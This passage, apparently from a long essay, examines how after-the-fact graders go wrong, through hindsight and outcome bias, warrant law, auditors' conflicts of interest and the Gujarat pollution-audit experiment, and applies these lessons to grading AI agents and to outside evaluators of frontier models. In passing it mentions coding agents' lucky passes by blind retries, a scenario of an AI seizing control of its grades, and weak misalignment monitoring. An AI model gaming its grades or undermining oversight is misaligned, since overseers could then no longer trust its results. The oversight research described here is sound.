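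The hospital can keep some of this knowledge without letting the first reviewer decide the grade. She could record facts such as phone calls and changed delivery dates in a dated file as they happen, before anyone knows how the purchase will turn out. The second reviewer would grade from that file and the delivery records, and could ask her about facts but not about what grade the agent deserves. The first reviewer would still choose what to write down, but on day 40 she would not yet know which facts she would need to defend herself. Auditors who have to revisit their own earlier opinions have a similar problem, further complicated by the fact that the client pays them.

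## How knowing the outcome distorts a judgment

Even a reviewer who had no part in the purchase knows on day 180 how it turned out. If firm A's gloves arrived six weeks late because of a port strike, knowing this may lead her to overestimate how foreseeable the strike was on day 0. This is called hindsight bias. Or she may accept that the strike was unlikely but still mark the choice down because it ended badly, instead of judging it by what was known on day 0. This is called outcome bias.

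Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate the chance of each of four possible endings. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while people who had been told that the British won gave it 57%. Groups told of a different ending also overrated the one they were given. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the bias remained. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists later studies that found the bias in surgeons reviewing cases and nurses evaluating employees.

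Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. Students rated medical decisions and gambles more favourably when they turned out well, although those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of one of the medical cases. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain, whose doctor decided to perform an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy. They were also told the risk that the operation would kill him. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The version in which he died appears to have stated a lower risk, 2% instead of 8%, so the lower-rated decision was the safer one. A later round of the study gave similar results.

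Since the question stated the risk, participants didn't have to guess what the doctor could have foreseen. In real cases the odds are often unclear, and then the outcome can be evidence about the decision. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts handle such evidence inconsistently. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that the agent did or didn't check firm A's references. If 5% of purchases go badly after a check and 20% without one, a bad purchase raises the probability that the agent skipped the check from 50% to 80%. Lowering the grade is then reasonable. But if the file shows that the agent did check, the bad result no longer counts against it in this way.

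### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment of a precaution. In their study, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge in winter and flood the riverbank. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage.

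American courts often decide whether leaving out a precaution was negligent by checking whether it would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. Here the participants had to decide whether the chance of a flood was above 10% a year, which would have made the operator worth hiring.

| What participants heard | Share who favoured the operator or held the city liable |
|---|---|
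| A planning hearing before the first winter | 24.0% |
| A trial after a flood | 57.7% |
| The same trial, with an added warning about hindsight | 56.0% |

Most participants who knew about the flood called the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the others would have made. They also rated a flood as more probable than the others did. In both trials, the judge had told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

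The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants decided individually rather than discussing the case as a jury would, and a trial, unlike a planning hearing, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that the error could partly lie with the people judging beforehand, who may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. Either way, someone who acts reasonably by an early grader's standards can expect a harsh grade from a late one.

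### Deciding before the search

One way to keep an outcome from influencing a judgment is to make the judgment first. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police generally need a warrant to search a home. Before the search, a judge reads an officer's sworn statement and decides whether there is probable cause, meaning good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime. If police search without a warrant, a judge may have to decide later whether the search was legal and whether to exclude what they found from the trial. By then the judge knows what they found, such as a kilogram of cocaine.

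The legal scholar William Stuntz argued in 1991 that the essence of the warrant process is its timing. A magistrate who decides before the search can't be swayed by evidence that nobody has found yet. Bowman (2014), in *Full Disclosure*, adds that an early decision also stops the result of the search from influencing what police say they knew beforehand. Stuntz also argued that the more an officer has to write down in advance, the greater the risk that someone will later expose a false statement.

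Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012) point out in *Taking Warrants Seriously* that judges reviewing finished searches mostly see defendants who are obviously guilty, so the judges are understandably reluctant to throw out the evidence. Bar-Gill and Friedman also expect warrants to help even when magistrates are careless, because an officer who has to give reasons may notice that they are weak. When Pittsburgh required its police to report searches in detail, the number of searches fell sharply with no meaningful change in crime. The hospital could similarly require its agent to record its reasons and the risks it sees on day 0. The day-180 reviewer could then also check her memory against that record.

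However, the best direct test found no sign that judges need this protection when they rule on probable cause. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) gave hypothetical cases to 900 state and federal judges in three experiments. Some judges ruled before the search and others ruled afterwards, knowing what it had found. Knowing the result distorted the judges' estimates of what the search was likely to find, but the two groups ruled similarly, which surprised the researchers.

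Hindsight can still bias judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Those who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Hindsight may affect rulings on negligence more than rulings on probable cause because negligence depends directly on how foreseeable the harm was, which is the estimate that hindsight distorts. For probable cause, a judge can compare the facts with a large body of earlier rulings instead of estimating a probability. If this is right, a reviewer with detailed precedents for grading purchases would be less vulnerable than one who has to judge whether the agent should have expected a strike.

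A judge who doesn't know the outcome can still decide badly. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and the median review took three minutes. They opened, read and approved one in ten within a minute. When de Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of the warrants, they found clear failures, which suggests that the high approval rate isn't only due to police bringing strong cases. The judge hears only from the police, much as the hospital's reviewer reads only the agent's memo on day 0.

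Orin Kerr, another legal scholar, makes a related objection in *Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure*. Some magistrates refuse to approve computer searches unless the police accept conditions on the search, such as limits on which files they may open or a deadline for returning the computer. Kerr considers this unconstitutional and unwise. In his view, magistrates' advance judgments of what will be reasonable are "highly error-prone" when they hear from only one side, and the conditions end up forbidding reasonable methods. Later court cases are about whether the police obeyed the conditions, so courts don't learn which methods are reasonable.

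Kerr objects to these conditions, not to warrants themselves. His argument suggests that the hospital's reviewer could sensibly approve a supplier on day 0 but should hesitate to decide in advance how the agent must respond to every possible delay.

### Telling late reviewers to ignore the outcome

The law sometimes requires people who judge an action afterward to disregard what they have learned since. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges and juries must assess a police officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight.

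The business judgment rule protects company directors from hindsight by focusing on how they made a decision. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they believed to be the company's interest. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, a court won't ask whether the decision was wise, however much money it lost. Courts therefore mostly avoid the difficult task that the *Graham* standard requires, which is to judge a decision while disregarding its known outcome.

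The evidence that instructions help is weak. In the Duluth experiment, jurors who got the extra warning were told that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked to think of ways the flood might not have happened. The warning lowered the share who held the city liable by less than two percentage points. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but Kamin and Rachlinski report that in earlier research, warning people about the bias, urging them to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers had all failed.

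Making people work out specific alternatives has worked better. In the studies that reduced the bias, participants had to state reasons events might have turned out differently, whereas the Duluth jurors only had to imagine it. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that this works because people who know an outcome look for its causes and neglect the facts that pointed the other way, so thinking harder without considering alternatives can strengthen the bias. They note that nobody had tested the technique on judges deciding criminal negligence.

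The hospital could require the reviewer to write down, before she grades, two ways the purchase might have gone well and the evidence for each on day 0. It could also hide the outcome from her. Legal scholars have proposed something similar, in which one jury decides on negligence without learning what happened. It is hard to hide a flood from a jury when the trial is about the flood, but it is easier to remove the outcome from a purchasing file. But if the reviewer doesn't know the outcome, she is as vulnerable to a misleading memo as she was on day 0.

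### When luck averages out

A court judges only one flood, so it can't average out the bad luck behind a wrong verdict, as training can over thousands of results. If the reviewer gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, some good choices get a 0, but A's grades still average 0.8, and she never has to decide which failures the agent could have foreseen. If she instead tries to grade each purchase by what the agent knew, she removes some of the luck but has to estimate the odds, and hindsight bias and the memo can again influence her estimates.

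This works only if the grades reflect how good or bad the results were. Suppose purchases from a very cheap firm, D, succeed 90% of the time. Each success gains the hospital 1, but each failure closes operating theatres and loses it 10. For A, a failure merely saves nothing.

| Firm | Chance of success | Value of a success | Value of a failure | True average value | Average grade if the reviewer marks only success or failure |
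|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 90% | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Training on these grades favours D, although the hospital would be better off buying nothing than buying from D. More purchases would only make the wrong answer more certain, because the average would converge on 0.9.

Hindsight bias can also push training the other way. Suppose a purchase from an unfamiliar supplier has a value of 1 in 95% of cases and −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.9, while a purchase from a familiar one always has a value of 0.85. If the reviewer sees every failure as negligent in hindsight and grades it −3, the unfamiliar supplier's average grade falls to 0.8, and training favours the familiar supplier even though it is worse on average. Kamin and Rachlinski predict a similar effect in law, where companies that expect harsh verdicts will spend more on safety than the risks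 justify. Averaging can't remove this error either, since the reviewer always errs in the same direction.

Luck also averages out slowly when many results share it. If *n* grades have a correlation of ρ, they give as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent grades. A port strike, for example, may delay gloves for a hundred hospitals. If their grades have a correlation of 0.2, the developer learns about as much from all hundred as from five independent grades.

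In some kinds of work, a grader can separate luck from skill by looking at how the agent reached its result. *AgentLens* (2026) identified 122 "lucky passes" by coding agents, in which the agent produced a correct fix by a poor process, such as retrying blindly. These made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successes, depending on the model, and accounting for process quality changed how the models ranked. A developer who rewarded only correct fixes would also reinforce blind retries. But a grader who scores the process can penalise an unusual method that works, as early graders would have penalised AlphaGo's Move 37.

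### Disasters too rare to appear

Rare disasters are the hardest case because the grades may not reflect them at all. Suppose a way of buying gloves is worth 1 in 99% of purchases and −200 in the other 1%, perhaps because the supplier sometimes ships unsterile stock. Its average value is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01. The chance of no disaster in 20 purchases is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and every grade would then be perfect. With 50 purchases, the chance is still 61%. The hospital would need about 300 purchases, or six years' worth at 50 a year, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

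Choosing between agents by their records makes this worse. If the hospital tried ten agents that each took this risk on 20 purchases, about eight would have spotless records. A careful agent that paid more for tested gloves and earned 0.9 on every purchase would rank below all eight.

When a disaster does appear in training, its very bad grade can outweigh many good ones, as it should, but only if the algorithm preserves the size of that grade. A developer who limits rewards to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable turns the −200 into −1. The average reward is then 0.98, and training favours the dangerous method however many disasters occur.

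The hospital could look for warning signs that are more common than disasters, such as boxes with broken seals. It could also have an expert estimate the chance of contamination and subtract the expected harm from every grade. Like other surrogates, these measures make the grade partly a prediction again. But for risks this rare, the alternative is usually to reward the agent as if the risk didn't exist.

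### Do AI graders share these biases?

A model that replaces the reviewer may not make the same mistakes. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) is the most relevant recent test. Models read short descriptions of everyday situations and estimated the probability of a possible result. In separate runs, they learned that the result had happened but had to estimate its probability from the situation alone.

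People in the situation Fischhoff studied overrate the outcome they have heard about. The estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead moved slightly away from it, as if the models were overcorrecting. The instruction seems to have mattered for at least some models. Without it, Sonnet's estimates for the known outcome were 3.93 percentage points higher, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting were 0.85 points higher.

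This is more encouraging than the results for human jurors, but the situations came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. The models also estimated probabilities rather than grading anyone's decision. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines did show shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

A developer also cannot assume that models copy human biases in general. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models imitate individual participants from the *Twin-2K-500* study. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 bias effects chosen from the human data.

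Hindsight can also reach an unbiased grader through the file. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) studied tests in which AI systems diagnose patients from case descriptions. Hospital staff often write the underlying records after they know the diagnosis, so they may leave out symptoms that turned out not to matter. These cases were much easier for models to diagnose than versions rebuilt from what was known when the patient arrived. The difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the later records may also contain more information. At the purchasing office, a bid summary written on day 180 might mention firm A's dependence on a single port and omit its ten years of punctual deliveries. A grader who read it would conclude that the agent had ignored an obvious warning, even if she set aside the late gloves.

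The hospital could test its own model grader for outcome bias with Baron and Hershey's design. It would take a file written on day 0 that states the known risks, add a good ending to one copy and a bad ending to another, and have the model grade the agent's decision in each. The endings should depend on something the agent couldn't have known or influenced, such as a strike. Any difference between the two grades would measure how much the model rewards luck.

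## What auditing shows about graders' own interests

An auditor of company accounts does much the same job as the hospital's reviewer on day 180. She examines a year that has already ended, using invoices, bank statements and stock counts, and nothing she writes can change what the company did. But the company usually chooses her, pays her and decides whether to rehire her. Auditing is therefore a good test of whether graders who judge after the fact stay honest when they have something to gain.

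### The value of next year's fee

In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why an auditor might go easy on a client that has offered her nothing. A new auditor has to learn how a company works, so the first audit costs more than later ones. A rival would face the same initial expense, so the current auditor can charge more than her costs without losing the client. She loses this future profit if the client dismisses her.

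Suppose an audit costs 140 in the first year and 100 in each of the next four. From the second year on, the auditor charges 110 a year. A rival who took over in the second year would spend 440 over the remaining four years, the same amount the current auditor charges, so the rival can't undercut her without losing money. She makes 10 a year, or 40 in total. Auditors compete for this profit at the start, which drives the first fee down to 100, or 40 below cost.

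Regulators had worried that such low opening bids compromised auditors' independence. DeAngelo argued that an auditor's independence suffers because of the 40 she still expects to earn, and that the opening loss does no harm by itself because she can't recover it by changing her report.

Suppose she discovers that the company has overstated its profits. If she reports this, there is a 50% chance that the company dismisses her, so she loses 20 on average. If she keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out and she loses a quarter of her other clients, each also worth 40 to her.

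| Number of other clients | Average loss from reporting | Average loss from keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 |

She gains by keeping quiet if she has ten other clients, but by reporting if she has forty. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should do better work because they have more to lose. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) likewise treats the spread of an auditor's income over many clients as the main private incentive for quality. But a partner's incentives can differ from the firm's. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more.

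The developer in the hospital example had to make the reviewer believe its promise of a discount. DeAngelo's client doesn't have to promise anything, as long as it is free to choose next year's auditor.

Credit rating agencies face similar incentives, since many collect fees from the companies they rate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies appeared to have more business at stake.

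The evidence on auditors' other income is less consistent. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies that bought more consulting and other services from their auditors were more likely to report earnings that just met analysts' forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between the fees for such services and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail.

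### Auditors who believe their own reports

DeAngelo's auditor knows that she is hiding something, but Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that bias is often unconscious. They called the process "moral seduction". An auditor who has worked with a company's managers for years hears their explanations first and would like them to be right. When she judges how many customers will fail to pay their bills, she accepts a slightly optimistic figure. The next year's figure is a little more optimistic, but it looks reasonable beside the one she already accepted.

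If this is right, threatening auditors with punishment for fraud or urging them to be honest will do little, because few of them think they are committing fraud. Removing the interest would be more effective, for example by giving auditors fixed terms during which the client can't dismiss them, and by forbidding them to sell the client other services or take jobs there.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman later tested part of the argument in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). They assigned participants to the buyer's or the seller's side and asked them to estimate the value of a fictional company. Those on the seller's side gave higher values, even when participants gave private estimates and earned money for being objective, so participants seem to have believed what they said. The managers in Angelovski and colleagues' hiring experiment were similarly biased even when inaccurate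 grades cost them money.

As with persuasion, later evidence helps less when it needs interpreting. The hospital's reviewer would find it hard to deceive herself about how many boxes arrived late, but she could discount the surgeons' complaints by convincing herself that they complain about every new supplier.

### Pollution readings in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives changes their reports comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

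Everyone involved told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and some paid as little as 10,000. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions:

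| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-measurement | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

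Engineering colleges re-measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and the rules barred the colleges from ever auditing these plants themselves. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors or using the results to set their pay. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones.

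False reports of this kind were about 80% less common under the reformed system, a drop of 23 percentage points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more honestly at plants under the reformed system than at the others, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell at the reformed plants. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

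Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, pooled fees, higher fees and re-measurement. Their evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect in the second year. But every auditor in the reformed system received the new terms at the same time, so this evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

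The researchers also give reasons why each part might fail alone. A higher fee wouldn't stop a plant from secretly paying the auditor. Re-measurement would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business. A randomly assigned auditor would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than usual, while the fee rose by only about 21,000, so without checks the average auditor would have earned more by inventing the readings. The paper cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

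The auditors in the usual system visited before they wrote their reports, and anyone with a sampling kit could collect the evidence. They still filed false reports, because honest ones could lose them business. This is strong evidence that grading after the fact is not enough. It is weaker evidence about unconscious bias, because inventing a reading is hard to do by accident, and measuring a concentration takes much less interpretation than judging whether a company's customers will pay. The reforms might therefore help less with graders who deceive themselves.

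### When auditors have to correct themselves

When a company restates its accounts, it admits that the published figures were wrong. The auditor who approved those figures then has to admit that she missed the error, which gives her a reason not to find it. If auditors resist correcting themselves, new auditors should find more old errors than the auditors who approved the accounts.

Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans looked for this in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017). American rules require the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years, so many changes happen on schedule and not because of a quarrel with the client. After a change, companies discovered and announced more restatements, but the number of reporting periods with errors stayed the same. This suggests that new partners were better at finding their predecessors' mistakes but no better at preventing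 their own.

The result fits the theory that people defend their earlier opinions, but it doesn't prove it, because a new partner may also notice things that the old one had stopped looking at. Bringing in a whole new audit firm also has risks. Carcello and Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent reporting was more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client than in later years, perhaps because a new firm doesn't yet know where to look. When the US Congress reformed auditing in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt it.

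Congress created a body to inspect auditors' work after the fact. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out, which let Lamoreaux (2016) compare foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The possibility of a later check seems to have made auditors stricter, although countries that refused inspection may have differed in other ways.

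Inspections help less if the auditor knows where inspectors will look. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because senior staff had used stolen lists of upcoming inspections to revise the files of audits they had already finished. In Gujarat, auditors knew that a fifth of their readings would get a second measurement, but they didn't know which ones.

Evidence on legal liability is more mixed. American auditors face stricter liability for the accounts a company publishes when it first sells shares to the public than for its ordinary annual accounts. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) found that auditors allowed less optimistic accounting when the stricter liability applied. Yet Lennox and Li (2012) found no evidence that audits got worse when British firms changed their legal form to protect partners' personal assets from lawsuits. Concern for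 their reputations, or the liability that remained, may have been enough to keep partners careful.

### Graders who gain from what they grade

An auditor usually has an interest in her next fee, while someone who grades an AI system may already have profited from its actions. By day 180, the hospital's agent has taken over work the purchasing office used to do, and the office has spent the savings, which were only a forecast on day 0.

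Suppose the agent saves the purchasing office 50 in staff time but costs the wards 80 in torn gloves and wasted hours, so the hospital as a whole loses 30. The reviewer can see both figures on day 180, but her own department receives the savings, and waiting has given her no more reason to care about the wards' losses. If she gives those losses only half as much weight as her office's savings, she values the agent's work at 50 − 40 = 10 and grades it a success. Training on her grades would then favour purchases that move costs from her office to the wards.

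Developers have a larger interest of the same kind. A company that reviews a model some months after release has already earned revenue from it. Its employees often hold shares, including some who judge whether the models are safe. Paying safety staff in cash rather than shares would reduce this conflict of interest. But if it also lowered their total pay, fewer people might choose safety work over building more capable models.

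An outside evaluator can have interests too, even if it takes no fee. It may need the company's permission to study the next model, or rely on the company's products in its own business.

### How outsiders evaluate frontier models in 2026

The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers of advanced AI agents could lose control of them. Donors and a small contract with the European Union's AI office fund it. It has accepted no money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but those companies give it extensive free access to their models. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money.

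An auditor does need information from the company it audits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR says its conclusions didn't change during the process, although it made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments.

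Jurkovic and colleagues' review was critical. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that version could tell.

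Anthropic has since changed the terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their findings. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information. But METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material, so readers could tell when to discount a conclusion for missing evidence.

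Other evaluators work on different terms from METR's. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

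This is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a finding that leading models are unsafe could hurt its other work. Its evaluators may still be honest, and, as DeAngelo and Arruñada would stress, a firm with many other clients has a reputation to protect. But this pressure would remain even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

Some critics also doubt that METR is independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it evaluates and works under access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would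 generally have to step aside. The essay also rejects a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank can't send its supervisors away.

METR's record counts against the simplest form of this criticism. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

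These disagreements probably did Anthropic little harm. A harder test would come if METR concluded that a profitable model should be withdrawn. In DeAngelo's terms, METR has no fee to lose, but if Anthropic ended its access, it would lose the benefit of the time it has spent learning how the company works. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. If an early one overlooked something important, METR may now be the group best placed to notice, and it would have to correct its own work.

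Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the scenario in which an AI seizes control of its grades, now works at METR. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Publishing the evidence would also help against bias that evaluators don't notice in themselves, because readers with different interests could interpret it. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator about anything left out of the report to protect the company's trade secrets.

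### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Random assignment needs several evaluators who could do the same job. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms during the experiment, and each visit took about a day. Anthropic names METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and says it is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. These groups have different skills, so a lottery among them would often pick an unsuitable one. Giving more evaluators deep access would also create more ways for secrets to leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

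Because a new evaluator needs time to learn how a company works, frequent lotteries would waste much of its effort. A draw every few years would be more practical, provided the company couldn't end the appointment early. In the earlier example, an auditor with a guaranteed five-year term would keep her 40 whether or not she reported the overstated profits. If another lottery chose the next auditor, she would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. Someone other than the developer would have to run the draw and guarantee the evaluator access, which the companies' current pledges to work with outside evaluators don't by themselves ensure.

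Pooled fees would be easier to arrange. Each developer could pay a share based on its revenue or computing power, and an independent body would pay evaluators the same amount whatever they found. As in Gujarat, the fee would have to be high enough to cover thorough work. The pool would also need to pay for the use of models that companies now provide free, since a company that can withdraw free access has some of the same influence as one that pays the fee. Evaluators might have to give up other business with the companies they assess, as American auditors have had to do for many services since 2002.

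Hospitals could do something similar on a small scale. Twenty hospitals that use the same purchasing agent could pay into a fund that sends each of them a randomly chosen reviewer from another hospital. The reviewer wouldn't have benefited from any labour the agent saved in the office she was grading, and the developer wouldn't know in advance whom to pressure.

When there are many grades, a second reviewer can re-check just a sample of them. If she independently regrades a random 20% of purchases, she has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of examining at least one of ten inflated grades. But she needs the same evidence as the first reviewer. Gujarat's engineering colleges could return to the same chimney about ten days later, but an AI model may have changed by then. Its developer would have to keep the old version and the records of what it did, and the first evaluator would have to keep exact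 instructions for every test. Even METR's unusually open report on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code, as Cotra acknowledges.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder still, because someone has to know the right answer. Pollution has standard units and legal limits, but Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. If evaluators instead earned more for agreeing with one another, one that found a problem the others had missed would lose money.

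Duflo and colleagues mention an economic theory that suggests a partial solution. In a 2012 paper, Rahman proposed that whoever hires a monitor should sometimes secretly change the thing being monitored and see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could train a hidden flaw into a test model and pay evaluators for finding it, and a hospital could slip a falsified delivery record into a purchasing file. The regulator or hospital would then know the right answer, at least for the kinds of faults people already know how to plant.
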